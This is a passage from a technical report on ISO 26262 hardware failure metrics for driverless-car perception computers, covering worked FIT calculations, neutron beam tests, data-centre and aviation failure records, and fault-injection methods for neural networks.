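LFM = 1 − *L* / (*F* − *S* − *R*).

The **probabilistic metric for random hardware failures** (PMHF) is an absolute rate. The 2018 edition defines it as an average probability of failure per hour over the operational lifetime, a measure that reliability engineers had not commonly used, according to *Calculating Probability Metric for Random Hardware Failures (PMHF)* (2018). For a part with one safeguard it is approximately

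PMHF ≈ *S* + *R* + ½ × *D* × *L* × *T*,

where *D* is the rate of dangerous faults that the safeguard catches, *L* is now the rate of latent faults in the safeguard, and *T* is the lifetime in hours. The last term covers the case in which the safeguard breaks first and the part it protects fails later. The chance that the safeguard has already broken grows from zero to about *L* × *T* over the car's life, so on average it is half that. Sakurai (2017), in *Generalized Formula for the Calculation of a Probabilistic Metric*, derives this term and adds a similar one for safeguard faults that a periodic test reveals. There the test interval replaces the lifetime, which makes the term tiny.

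| Metric | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPFM | at least 90% | at least 97% | at least 99% |
| LFM | at least 60% | at least 80% | at least 90% |
| PMHF | below 10^(−7) per hour (100 FIT) | below 10^(−7) per hour (100 FIT) | below 10^(−8) per hour (10 FIT) |

Das and Taylor list the same PMHF limits and note that the standard recommends but does not require the limit for ASIL B. *Hardware Development per ISO 26262 Part 5*, an online summary, gives the same latent-fault targets. ASIL A has no target for any of the three metrics.

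The absolute limit is necessary because a dangerous chip can still score a high percentage. Take a computer with 1,000 FIT of faults, of which 12 FIT violate the safety goal. Its SPFM is 98.8%, below the 99% that ASIL D requires. If the designers add memory with 200 FIT of harmless faults, the SPFM rises to 99.0% and the computer passes, though it is as dangerous as before. The formula counts only safety-related hardware, which should prevent this, but deciding what is safety-related takes judgement. IEC 61508, the industrial standard from which ISO 26262 derives, uses a similar ratio, and Thomas, in *ISO 26262 Fault Metrics Intro*, calls it notorious for inspiring "numbers games".

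If a very large processor has 10,000 FIT of faults, 99% coverage still leaves 100 FIT, ten times the ASIL D limit, so it would need 99.9% coverage. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) warns that automated driving needs hardware several orders of magnitude more powerful than traditional car electronics, which makes many of the standard's detailed analyses very burdensome or even impossible.

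A manufacturer can also comply without calculating a PMHF. The chipmaker Infineon describes the PMHF as one of two alternative methods in Part 5. The other method examines each possible cause of a safety goal violation separately. This can be a sound way to find weak parts, but it may not give an authority a total failure rate to compare with the rest of the safety case.

### A perception computer with 1,000 FIT

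Consider an invented perception computer for a driverless car, with 1,000 FIT of raw faults and an ASIL D goal of braking for pedestrians. Its engineers sort the faults as follows:

| Group | Rate |
|---|---|
| Safe faults | 550 FIT |
| Dangerous faults that a safeguard catches and reports | 392 FIT |
| Latent faults in the safeguard | 50 FIT |
| Residual faults | 8 FIT |

The safeguard catches 392 of 400 FIT of dangerous faults, so its diagnostic coverage is 98%. In total, 99.2% of faults are either caught or harmless on their own, so the SPFM is 99.2%, which passes. The LFM is 1 − 50/992, or 95.0%, which also passes.

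The engineers need an operating lifetime to calculate the PMHF. Das and Taylor use 9,500 hours as typical for a car. If any latent fault disables the whole safeguard, the two-fault term is about 0.09 FIT, and the PMHF is 8.1 FIT. A robotaxi that drives ten hours a day reaches 9,500 hours in less than three years. Over 50,000 hours, the two-fault term would be about 0.5 FIT, which is still small but more than five times as large.

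The computer passes all three tests, but it leaves less than 2 of the 10 FIT allowed for the safety goal. The camera, power supply, brake actuator and any other part whose failure can violate that goal have to share the remainder. By comparison, *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* describes a control unit rated at 3 FIT, which leaves 7 FIT for the other parts.

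Next, suppose that the engineers overestimated the safe faults by one percentage point, so that these make up 54% of the total instead of 55%. Another 10 FIT can then violate the safety goal. The effect depends on how many of these extra faults the safeguard happens to catch:

| Extra faults caught | Residual faults | SPFM | Result for ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 8.2 FIT | 99.2% | Passes, with slightly less to spare |
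| 80% | 10 FIT | 99.0% | Uses the entire failure limit |
| None | 18 FIT | 98.2% | Fails both the SPFM and the PMHF |

The bottom row is quite plausible. Engineers put safeguards where they expect dangerous faults, so a fault they wrongly classed as safe may well have no safeguard.

An error in the raw failure rate can change the PMHF without changing the SPFM. If the computer really has 2,000 FIT of faults in the same proportions, its residual faults double to 16 FIT and it fails the PMHF limit, but its SPFM stays at 99.2%. Das and Taylor point out that component reliability data vary widely, and they describe a quantified fault tree as a "structured record of the analyst's best understanding", not a proof of safety. A PMHF of 8.1 FIT calls for the same caution, because the data behind it are too uncertain for the decimal place to mean much.

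### Why it is hard to call a neural network's faults "safe"

In the power-steering example, engineers can classify a fault by studying the circuit, because too much motor current turns the wheels whether the road is empty or full. But the effect of a flipped bit in a perception network's weights depends on the scene. The fault may change nothing on a clear motorway, yet lower the network's confidence in detecting a pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk just enough that it misses them.

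The cautious approach is to call a fault safe only if it does no harm in any realistic scene, but no test can cover every scene. One could instead average over typical driving and count a fault as 99.9% safe if it does harm in one scene in a thousand. The result then depends on the choice of scenes, and a test set with few pedestrians at dusk will make the computer look safer than it is.

Averaging also leaves out how long a fault lasts. Suppose a flipped weight makes the network miss one in a thousand of the pedestrians it would otherwise detect, and the car has to brake for ten pedestrians an hour. If the computer reloads its weights almost at once, the fault will very probably do no harm. But if it doesn't reload them during a ten-hour shift, the chance of missing at least one of those pedestrians is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%.

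The exposure rating already accounts for how often the hazardous situation occurs. If an analyst treated faults that matter only for pedestrians in dark coats at dusk as mostly safe because such scenes are rare, and reduced the failure rate accordingly, the analysis would count that rarity twice.

Published fault-injection results do not settle the matter either. In *Pre-Silicon Verification of Software Safety Mechanisms*, Nabil, Saied and colleagues injected faults into an emulated Nvidia accelerator that was sorting small pictures into ten classes. Single faults in critical signals reduced accuracy by about 10%, and 32 simultaneous faults reduced it by 95%. The 10% is an average, so it could mean that every fault spoils a tenth of the pictures or that one fault in ten spoils nearly all of them. If any fault that spoils a picture counts as unsafe, no fault would be safe in the first case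 and 90% would be safe in the second. The standard also counts violations of a safety goal, and a misclassified picture may or may not be one.

The share of safe faults also applies to only one version of one network, because retraining changes the weights and therefore which flipped bits matter. *ACCESS* (2024) describes a software tool that recalculates the SPFM automatically whenever engineers change the failure analysis, but someone still has to supply the new share.

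A manufacturer can avoid much of the difficulty by claiming fewer safe faults. If the engineers in the example claimed only 300 FIT as safe, 650 FIT would be dangerous, and the safeguard would need 98.8% coverage to keep the residual faults at 8 FIT. If they claimed none, it would need about 99.2%. This is a fairly small increase from 98%, and nobody would have to predict what each flipped bit does in traffic. However, the safeguard must then detect faults whatever their effect on the picture, as a second computation of the same result can. A check for implausible objects would not be enough on its own.

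### Splitting a requirement between two channels

Meeting ASIL D with a single large processor is difficult, so ISO 26262 allows ASIL decomposition, in which engineers split a requirement between redundant channels. Two channels developed to ASIL B can together meet an ASIL D requirement if they are sufficiently independent. For example, one channel could detect pedestrians with cameras and the other with radar or lidar. Engineers write the level of each channel as B(D), with the original level in brackets.

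The split relaxes the development requirements for each channel, but the limits on random hardware failures still apply to the safety goal at its original level. A manufacturer that describes its camera computer as ASIL B(D) must therefore show that the two channels together stay below 10 FIT.

Redundancy makes this easy if the channels fail independently. Suppose each channel has 100 FIT of permanent faults that would make it miss pedestrians without an alarm. Over a 9,500-hour life, independent faults would make both channels fail at an average rate of about 0.1 FIT. But if 5% of the faults hit both channels at once, perhaps through a shared power supply or an overheated enclosure, they contribute 5 FIT, about 50 times as much. The evidence for independence therefore matters far more than the exact failure rate of each channel. That evidence is also easy to overrate, since Das and Taylor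 cite evidence that analysts tend to believe events are independent when they are drawn separately in a fault tree, even when observation shows a correlation.

How the car combines the channels also matters, because redundancy that helps with one safety goal can make another harder to meet. ISO gives the example of an airbag with two accelerometers and two firing circuits, which inflates only if both circuits close. This prevents an unwanted inflation, but the same design would be wrong for pedestrian detection, because one faulty channel could stop the car from braking. If either channel can trigger the brakes, a missed pedestrian requires two faults, but a single fault in either channel can make the car brake unnecessarily.

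Engineers can compare such designs before building them. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) compares several ways of distributing an ASIL D guidance system's functions across hardware. Dynamic fault trees can represent the order in which parts fail, and the method can handle combinations of three or more faults, whereas most analyses under ISO 26262 stop at two. The paper quotes the standard's requirement for metrics "precise enough to differentiate between different architectures". Choosing the better of two designs requires less accurate numbers than predicting how often a fleet will fail, because an error that affects both designs equally does not change the choice.

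### Chips and fault injection

Part 11 of ISO 26262, first published in 2018, gives purely informative guidance on applying the standard to semiconductors. ISO describes it as a set of possible interpretations of the other parts and accepts that other interpretations may also be valid. Two chipmakers could therefore classify the same flipped bit differently and both comply, so a failure rate on a data sheet is of limited use without the assumptions behind it.

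Chipmakers usually develop a vision processor as a "safety element out of context", meaning they design it for an assumed use rather than a specific car. The most important assumption is about the network that will run on it. Chipmakers can estimate how often the processor's memory and circuits fail, but they cannot know which faults will make an unknown network miss a pedestrian. Only the company that combines the chip, network and car can complete the failure-rate calculation, and it needs detailed fault data from the chipmaker, not just a total failure rate.

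Fault injection is the main way to test the assumptions about safeguards. Part 5 lists it among the hardware integration tests, to check that the safeguards work as specified, and recommends it more strongly for ASIL C and D. Part 4 also lists it for testing the integrated system and the whole vehicle. The first edition (ISO, 2011) lets a manufacturer replace a listed method with another if it gives a rationale, so fault injection is not strictly required. The standard also doesn't specify how many faults to inject.

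Such tests can show that a safeguard is much weaker than expected. Nabil and colleagues injected 82 stuck-at faults into a small communication controller and tested three software checks. A checksum caught 48.7% of the faults, reading data back after writing it caught 65.0%, and a timeout caught 44.0%. The read-back check and the timeout together caught 96.3%, because each caught faults the other missed. To turn any of these figures into diagnostic coverage as the standard defines it, the calculation would also have to weight each fault by how often it occurs in real hardware.

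### What the AI standards add

ISO 26262 does not cover the mistakes a perception network makes when its hardware is working correctly. In *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan (2026) consider ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 insufficient for automation at Levels 3 to 5 and recommend adding two other standards. ISO/PAS 8800 deals specifically with AI components.

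| Standard | Subject | Use for hardware faults | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Systems that work as built but do not perform well enough | Helps to find scenes in which perception is weak, where testers can then inject faults | The faults themselves, which belong to ISO 26262 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components in road vehicles | Names random hardware errors in AI components as a source of risk | A separate failure limit for AI, or a fixed share of safe faults |
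| ISO/TS 5083 | Level 3 and 4 driving systems | Places hardware evidence in a safety case for the whole vehicle and continues after sale | Binding requirements, since it is guidance |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous products | Demands an argument and evidence for each claim, including claims about dependability | A pass mark for failure rates |

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, comes closest to addressing bit flips in a network's weights. It covers random hardware errors alongside design errors and inadequate outputs, so a manufacturer that follows it must account for chip faults when analysing the network. The ISO 26262 metrics still apply, and the manufacturer still estimates the share of faults that are safe.

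ISO/TS 5083 and UL 4600 address the vehicle as a whole. According to BSI, the British standards body, ISO/TS 5083 covers safety by design, verification and validation, and activities after deployment. Mudunuri and colleagues say it also includes risk criteria and validation metrics, and that UL 4600 covers tools and safety culture as well as the vehicle. Both standards would lead an assessor to ask why the manufacturer believes that 55% of faults are safe, but neither sets a threshold for accepting the answer.

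The hardest cases combine a hardware fault with a scene that the network already finds difficult. Suppose a flipped bit in one of the network's weights slightly lowers its confidence in every pedestrian. The network still detects them all in daylight, so an analysis under ISO 26262 that uses daylight pictures may class the fault as safe. An analysis under ISO 21448 will show that dusk is difficult for the network, but it assumes sound hardware and may rate performance at dusk as just good enough. Both conclusions can be correct under their own assumptions, yet the car with the fault will miss pedestrians at dusk. To find such failures, engineers have to inject faults while the network processes the scenes where it has the least margin when healthy. None of the four documents sets a minimum number of these tests.

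### The third edition

ISO 26262 is under revision, but the 2018 edition was still in force in early December 2026. ISO then listed its Part 5, which contains the hardware metrics, as "to be revised". The draft of the new Part 5 went to a twelve-week ballot on 14 October 2026, according to its ISO project record, so the ballot runs until early January 2027. Part 8, on supporting processes, entered its ballot on the same day.

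Part 11 is further behind. Its second working draft completed a comment period in March 2026 and had not reached the ballot stage. Chipmakers may therefore have to apply new hardware requirements while the semiconductor guidance still reflects the old ones. The consultancy Kugler Maag, in *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262*, expected no official release before 2027.

The new edition will affect driverless cars gradually, because the draft of Part 5 exempts systems already in production or under development when the edition appears. An authority that receives an application in 2027 or 2028 will therefore probably see hardware calculations based on the 2018 edition.

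## How often chips fail: radiation tests, field records and aviation's experience

Every calculation under ISO 26262 starts from a raw failure rate, such as the 1,000 FIT assumed for the example perception computer. Engineers measure the radiation-induced part of that rate by putting chips in a particle beam. They mostly predict the rate of permanent faults from handbooks and short stress tests, a much less reliable method. Data-centre records suggest that defects missed by factory tests could alone use up the 10 FIT allowed for an ASIL D goal.

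### From a neutron beam to a FIT rate

Most radiation-induced bit flips at ground level come from neutrons. Cosmic rays hit the upper atmosphere and set off showers of particles, including some neutrons that reach the ground. A neutron that strikes an atom in a chip can release enough charge to flip a stored bit. This happens too rarely to measure on a few chips in a laboratory, so engineers use a beam that delivers neutrons at a far higher rate. JESD89, a standard from the semiconductor industry body JEDEC, describes the method.

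The chip runs its program in the beam while a computer outside compares each output with the correct one. Engineers count the errors, *N*, and the fluence, *Φ*, which is the number of neutrons that crossed each square centimetre. Dividing one by the other gives the cross-section:

*σ* = *N* / *Φ*.

The cross-section is the area of an imaginary target that produces an error whenever a neutron hits it. Multiplying it by the natural flux, *φ*, gives errors per hour, and a further factor of a billion gives FIT:

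FIT = *σ* × *φ* × 10^9.

Engineers use New York City at sea level as the reference for natural flux, about 13 high-energy neutrons per square centimetre per hour.

Suppose a vision chip makes four silent errors while 10^10 neutrons cross each square centimetre. Its cross-section is then 4 × 10^(−10) cm², which corresponds to 5.2 FIT (failures per billion hours) on a New York street. The chip would take about 88,000 years to receive that many neutrons there, but just over half an hour in a beam of five million neutrons per square centimetre per second.

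Four errors are too few for a precise estimate. If errors occur independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, which gives these ranges for the same fluence:

| Silent errors | Estimated rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 FIT | 0 to 4.8 FIT |
| 4 | 5.2 FIT | 1.4 to 13.3 FIT |
| 20 | 26 FIT | 16 to 40 FIT |
| 100 | 130 FIT | 106 to 158 FIT |

With four errors, the true rate could be well below the 10 FIT limit or above it. If the engineers ran the beam ten times as long and saw 40 errors, the estimate would still be 5.2 FIT, but the interval would narrow to between 3.7 and 7.1 FIT. The longer run would take only five and a half hours of beam time.

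These intervals cover only random variation in the number of events counted. The neutron flux in Denver is roughly four times that in New York, so the same chip would have a rate of about 20 FIT there. Slow neutrons can also flip bits by reacting with boron-10, an isotope present in many chips, as EASA's *Single Event Effects on Aircraft Systems caused by Atmospheric Radiation* (2021) explains. A test using only fast neutrons would miss these flips and those caused by traces of radioactive material in the chip's packaging.

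### One fault, 39 wrong answers

A beam test also needs a rule for what counts as one error, because a single fault can cause many wrong answers. In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (2026), a machine-learning accelerator classified pictures while protons struck it. In one run of 100 pictures, the first 61 answers were correct and the other 39 were all "bird", although none of the pictures showed a bird. The fault took effect in the 23 to 24 milliseconds between two pictures, in data that the accelerator did not refresh for each new picture. Every health indicator stayed normal, and the operating system logged nothing.

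An engineer who counted each wrong answer separately would record 39 errors from what was probably a single fault, and would greatly overestimate the FIT rate.

The experiment is weak evidence about the failure rate in a car. The network only had to name what was in each picture, not locate pedestrians. The accelerator also ran on a programmable chip, which stores its circuit layout in memory that radiation can corrupt, a weakness most circuits in a fixed-design chip don't have. But a corrupted weight could produce a similarly long run of wrong answers on either kind of chip.

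One fault may also corrupt several bits. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes simulated faults in the logic gates of a production-class graphics processor (GPU), where most results with flipped bits had more than one. Such multi-bit errors can be much rarer in memory chips. *Space weather radiation impacts and mitigation for aircraft*, by Dyer, Ryden and colleagues, reports that only 2% of memory upsets in a 1996 Saab flight experiment affected more than one bit. A rate measured on memory chips is therefore a poor substitute for a beam test of the complete processor.

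### Permanent faults: handbooks and stress tests

For permanent faults, engineers usually start with a reliability handbook. It lists a base failure rate for each type of part, which they multiply by factors for temperature, voltage and other conditions. The temperature factor typically follows the Arrhenius equation:

exp[(*E* / *k*) × (1/*T*₁ − 1/*T*₂)].

Here *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the lower and higher temperatures in kelvin, *k* is Boltzmann's constant, and *E* is the activation energy, which expresses how strongly heat speeds up a particular kind of wear. Heating a chip from 55 °C to 85 °C multiplies its failure rate by about 8 if the activation energy is 0.7 electronvolts, but by only 3.3 if it is 0.4 electronvolts. Different kinds of wear have different activation energies, and a new processor has little field history to show which kind will dominate.

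Chipmakers also use stress tests to estimate failure rates. Suppose 231 chips run for 1,000 hours at 125 °C and none fails. If the activation energy is 0.7 electronvolts, the heat ages the chips about 78 times as fast as use at 55 °C, so the test represents some 18 million hours. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is then about 170 FIT (failures per billion hours). If the activation energy is 0.4 electronvolts, the limit rises to about 1,100 FIT. To demonstrate a rate of 10 FIT, the chipmaker would have to test almost 3,900 chips for the same time without a failure, even assuming 0.7 electronvolts. Safeguards can reduce the share of these faults that is dangerous, but they don't reduce the uncertainty in the raw failure rate.

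Handbook calculations also usually assume the failure rate stays constant. In practice, chips tend to fail more often at first, when manufacturing defects show up, and again late in life, when insulating layers break down or current has displaced metal in the wiring. A private car that lasts 9,500 driving hours may never reach the late phase, but a robotaxi that drives 50,000 hours might.

Some manufacturing defects escape the factory's tests. The factory applies a fixed set of test patterns to each chip, so it can miss a defect that disturbs only certain calculations or appears only at a certain temperature and voltage. Such a chip works almost all the time but occasionally gives a wrong result.

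### What data centres have found

Companies with very large computer fleets have found many of these chips. Meta detected silent data corruption in about one machine in 1,000, according to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), which cites Meta's analysis.

Converting this share into FIT requires an assumption about how many hours the defects took to appear. If they appeared steadily over five years of continuous operation, the rate would be 23 FIT per machine. If the same share of car computers became defective over 9,500 driving hours, the rate would be 105 FIT. Both rates exceed 10 FIT. But if the defects were there from the start, an hourly rate would be misleading, because one car in 1,000 would have a faulty computer on the day of sale. A fleet of a million would include a thousand such cars, and each could keep making the same kind of mistake until someone replaced its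 computer.

An approval authority would need to know how often each affected machine errs, as well as what share of machines are affected. A chip that miscalculates once a month is a very different hazard from one that corrupts every tenth camera image.

Failures that operators notice are easier to count than silent ones. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* reports one failure every three hours in a cluster of 16,384 GPUs. It attributes 30% of failures to the GPUs and their links and another 17% to their memory. That is about 6,100 FIT per GPU and 3,500 FIT for its memory. One dangerous silent fault for every 600 noticed GPU failures would use up the whole 10 FIT.

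Main memory, or DRAM, has a longer record. In *DRAM Errors in the Wild* (2009), Schroeder, Pinheiro and Weber analysed about two and a half years of data from most of Google's servers. More than 8% of memory modules had at least one error in a year. The average was 25,000 to 70,000 errors per billion hours for each megabit, orders of magnitude above earlier estimates. Permanent defects caused most of the errors, rather than radiation. A defective cell can produce an error every time the computer reads it, so there were far fewer separate faults than errors. Because permanent defects were so common, a beam test should not be treated as a complete measurement of the reliability of a car's memory.

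### What carries over to a car

Radiation results carry over best to self-driving cars because vibration and years of use have little effect on how often neutrons arrive, and engineers can adjust the neutron flux for altitude. Engineers still have to test the same chip that the car uses, running the same network, at a realistic voltage.

Permanent failure rates measured in servers apply much less well to cars. A server stays still at a fairly steady temperature, while a car's computer may start at −20 °C and be hot half an hour later. Each such cycle strains its solder joints, as does vibration. A server also runs 8,760 hours a year, while a private car driven an hour a day runs 365. The car's chip therefore suffers less wear from electric current, but its board goes through far more hot and cold cycles per hour of use.

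Error rates can depend heavily on a part's grade. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* cites a study of 1.53 million disk drives in which the cheaper "nearline" drives corrupted data at ten times the rate of enterprise drives. Car chips go through stricter qualification than many consumer parts, which should help, but nobody can assume they are more reliable than server chips by any particular factor.

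Cars also differ from servers in their workload. A server runs many programs, so a defect in one multiplier may seldom affect a result. A car runs the same network 20 or more times a second, and the same defect might affect every frame or none. A carmaker could find out which by running its own network on chips that data-centre operators have rejected. The experiment would be fairly cheap, but it would show only what the defects do, not how common they are in cars.

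### Tesla's recall of January 2025

Vehicle recalls give limited evidence of how often driving computers fail. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V-002* (2025) covers 239,382 cars whose computer boards could short-circuit when the car powered up. Tesla had counted 887 warranty claims and 68 field reports by 30 December 2024, and knew of no collisions or injuries. It estimated that 2% of the recalled cars had the defect.

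The 887 failures do not belong in an ISO 26262 calculation of random failure rates because the damage, though physical and permanent, came from a design mistake. They would correspond to about 18,500 FIT if each car had driven 200 hours. Tesla traced the short circuits to certain software releases on certain hardware, with cold weather adding to the risk. An over-the-air update changed the power-up sequence and prevented further damage, and Tesla offered to replace computers that were already damaged. Transport Canada called the cause a software problem.

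The failure was also obvious to the driver, because the rear-view display went blank when the driver shifted into reverse. The driver could use the mirrors instead. The recall is therefore not evidence that a perception network produced a wrong picture of the road.

Tesla found the problem after noticing an increase in computer replacements in November 2024, which implies that it had a normal replacement rate for comparison. That rate would include random permanent faults, and an approval authority could ask for it, along with the results of any laboratory examination of the returned boards. It would still leave out transient faults, because they don't require a garage to replace anything.

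### How aviation regulators treat radiation

At cruising altitude the neutron flux is several hundred times that at sea level, so aircraft makers have had to deal with bit flips for decades. The general safety rules for large aircraft are conventionally taken to require that catastrophic failures be rarer than one in a billion flight hours, or 1 FIT. Neither the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) nor the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets a separate limit for bit flips. In *Single event effect general risk to avionics*, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) also noted the lack of specific certification requirements.

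Earlier EASA guidance described a two-step analysis, top-down by the aircraft maker and bottom-up by its suppliers. The aircraft maker examines what a particle strike could do to the aircraft and sets design rules for its suppliers. Each supplier identifies the faults that radiation can cause in each component and shows how the component, the board or the wider system contains them. Applicants may use another method if it gives the same confidence.

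According to EASA, a dedicated memorandum, CM-AS-004, replaced this guidance in January 2018. EASA's *Overview of planned, under development, and final Certification Memoranda* (2025) lists the memorandum as final and applicable to large aeroplanes. The proposed text, which Dyer and colleagues quote, covers normal radiation but not solar flares, which could raise radiation by a factor of 300 or more. Under this text, airlines are expected to receive some warning and avoid high latitudes, which Dyer and colleagues consider unrealistic. They found that the international warning system issued no radiation advisory during a solar event on 11 November 2025.

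Solar events matter less on the ground. Dyer and colleagues estimate that an event as strong as the one in February 1956, which they expect every 50 to 70 years, would raise ground-level neutron counts about fiftyfold. Five hours at that level would expose a car to as many neutrons as about 250 normal hours. If a million cars with the 5.2 FIT chip drove for all five hours, the fleet would have one or two silent errors. There would be far more raw memory flips, which the cars would rely on error correction to handle.

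In *Single Event Effects Mitigation Techniques Report*, a study the FAA commissioned from the avionics maker Thales, Mutuel (2016) recommends deciding whether a system needs a radiation analysis by how badly its failure could affect the aircraft. More critical systems should have better supporting data. Mutuel also found that no single protection covers every kind of radiation effect. The report states that it is not FAA policy. IEC's *Process management for avionics* (2017) explains to aircraft makers how to convert beam results into rates at altitude, much as JESD89 does for ground level.

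Aviation also offers a way to recognise radiation faults in service when they leave no damage. EASA warns that crews may report malfunctions that engineers cannot reproduce, which are then logged as "no fault found". Dyer and colleagues describe an autopilot that developed faults about every 200 flight hours. The fault rate varied with altitude and latitude, as radiation does, and the designers changed the autopilot. A carmaker could compare memory-error logs from cars in Denver with those from cars in cities at sea level. If radiation caused most of the errors, the Denver cars should log about four times as many per hour.

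### The A320 flight-control computer

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without a command. The autopilot corrected the drop after four or five seconds, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French investigation agency BEA. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 22 of the 124 people on board suffered minor injuries, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) preliminary report reproduced in *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026).

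The suspected cause was the elevator and aileron computer (ELAC), which controls surfaces on the tail and wings. BEA thought the drop probably happened during a switchover between two of these computers. On 28 November, Airbus (2025) said its analysis indicated that strong solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls depend on. The same day, EASA ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected ELAC version, L104, before the next flight. The FAA estimated in *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) that about 550 of 2,007 US aircraft might need the work. Worldwide, the action affected about 6,000 aircraft, according to the Space.com article *Struck by a cosmic ray*.

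The authorities were more cautious about the cause. The NTSB's preliminary report names the design of the ELAC software as a possible contributing factor. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July, also calls a malfunction of the computer a possible contributing factor. Neither document mentions radiation. A separate EASA notice refers to a "susceptibility introduced by a software update" without stating what the computer was susceptible to.

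The timing also weakens Airbus's explanation. Clive Dyer, a radiation specialist at the University of Surrey, told Space.com that solar radiation on 30 October was unremarkable. He suspects a cosmic ray from outside the solar system, which can strike on any day. According to Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?*, Matthew Owens, a space physicist at the University of Reading, said it was still unknown whether a bit flip had caused the incident. A particle strike is therefore plausible but unproven, and the evidence that the particle came from the Sun is weak.

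Software can make a computer more vulnerable to radiation if it lacks checks for errors, as Daniels (2026) explains in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* Aircraft computers often repeat a calculation in several channels and compare the results. Software can also keep several copies of important data. Daniels's team did this for the landing gear of the Airbus A380, with a program that stored three copies and counted each corruption it found. Daniels suspects, without confirmation from Airbus, that L104 added a function that lacked such checks. If so, particles would flip bits as often as before, but more of the flips would affect the flight.

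Carmakers face this problem more often because they update perception software over the air. A manufacturer that relies on an old beam test must show that the test's result still holds after each update. A car also has less room to recover than an airliner at cruising altitude. In the four or five seconds that the A320's autopilot needed, a car at 50 km/h travels 55 to 70 metres.

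## How faults are injected, and how many trials a claim needs

Engineers run fault-injection campaigns to estimate what share of a chip's faults would make a car miss a pedestrian. Failure rates from beam tests and field records show only how often the chip develops faults. The campaigns are also easier to repeat than a beam test, which helps carmakers that often update their perception software.

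The result depends on where engineers inject the faults. Flipping bits in a network's weights is quick, but it has given results several times lower or higher than injecting faults closer to the hardware. If no trial ends badly, about 300 trials are enough to show that fewer than 1% of faults are dangerous, but showing that fewer than one in a million are dangerous takes about three million trials.

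### One injection, step by step

Suppose engineers want to know what hardware faults do to a network that detects pedestrians. They proceed as follows:

1. They run the network on a set of test images without any fault and save the results. This is the golden run.
2. They choose a place, a time and a fault model. For example, they might flip the highest exponent bit of one weight just before the tenth image, or hold one line of a multiplier at 1 throughout.
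3. They reset the system, introduce the fault and run the same images again.
4. They compare the new results with the golden run and classify the outcome.
5. They remove the fault and start again with the next one.

The reset prevents a corrupted weight left over from one trial from spoiling the next. The time of injection matters for transient faults in registers, the small, fast stores inside the processor, because the program may soon overwrite the flipped bit. To simulate a permanent fault, the tool forces the bit to the same value every time the program writes to it.

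Each trial has one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | What the engineers observe |
|---|---|
| Masked | The results match the golden run exactly |
| Detected | A safeguard, such as the memory's error check, raises an alarm |
| Crash | The program stops, hangs or delivers nothing |
| Silent corruption | The results differ from the golden run and nothing raises an alarm |

Most studies divide silent corruption into harmless and critical cases, but they define "critical" differently. *Evaluating the impact of Permanent Faults in a GPU* (Guerrero-Balaguera, Galasso and colleagues, 2022) counted a fault as critical if it made the network misclassify at least one test image. *ENFOR-SA* (Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) judged each faulty run on each image separately. If every fault made the network misclassify exactly one of a thousand test images, the 2022 method would report 100% of faults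 as critical, and the 2026 method would report 0.1%. An assessor therefore has to check the definition before comparing two percentages.

Both definitions suit networks that only name what is in a picture. A driving network needs a more detailed definition, because a fault that moves a bounding box by one pixel makes the output differ from the golden run's but does no harm.

### Faults in the network's numbers

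The quickest method is to change the network's weights or its activations, which are its intermediate results. PyTorchFI does this for networks built with PyTorch, a common software library. According to *Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator* (2022), the tester lists the values to corrupt, and a small function attached to each layer overwrites them while the network runs.

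*TensorFI* (2020) presents a similar tool for TensorFlow, another library. The tool can flip one bit in a single value or in every value that a calculation step outputs. It can also replace values with random numbers or set the whole output to zero, which crudely imitates a unit that has stopped working.

This level represents a flipped bit in the memory that holds the weights fairly well, provided the memory has no error correction. It needs no particular chip, so engineers can start before they have chosen one. But it has three blind spots:

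- It leaves out the circuits that decide which instruction runs next or which memory address to read, so it rarely if ever produces a crash.
- It usually treats every value as equally likely to suffer a fault. In a real accelerator, some values stay in the hardware much longer than others. Tyagi, Gan and colleagues (2022), in *Thales*, calculated that a weight in the first convolution layer of YOLOv3, an object detector, was about 60 times as likely to be hit as one in the twelfth.
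- It applies a flipped weight to every result that depends on it. If the flip happens in a register inside the accelerator, it may affect only four results before the next weight replaces it.

### Faults in program instructions

A second group of tools changes the program that runs the network. LLFI does this for ordinary processors and NVBitFI for Nvidia's GPUs. Each tool inserts instructions that alter a register just after the program writes to it. The altered program then runs on a real chip, so the error spreads through the calculation much as it would after a real fault.

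According to Nvidia's page on *NVBitFI*, some older tools need to recompile the program's source code, which may not be available. NVBitFI works on the compiled program instead. *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) uses both tools on a test bench where a real embedded computer drives a simulated car.

Instruction-level injection represents faults in registers and arithmetic units. It is slower than changing weights, but Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues report that injecting 7,000 faults into a small network takes only about 12 hours on one GPU. The method cannot directly inject faults into hardware that instructions don't refer to, such as the scheduler that assigns work or the units that fetch and decode instructions. Guerrero-Balaguera, Rodriguez Condia and dos Santos (2023) studied those units separately, partly because error-correcting codes cannot easily protect them.

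### Faults in the circuit

Chip designers describe circuits in a special programming language, and a simulator can use this description to calculate what every register holds in each clock cycle. Testers can then flip any bit, including those in control circuits.

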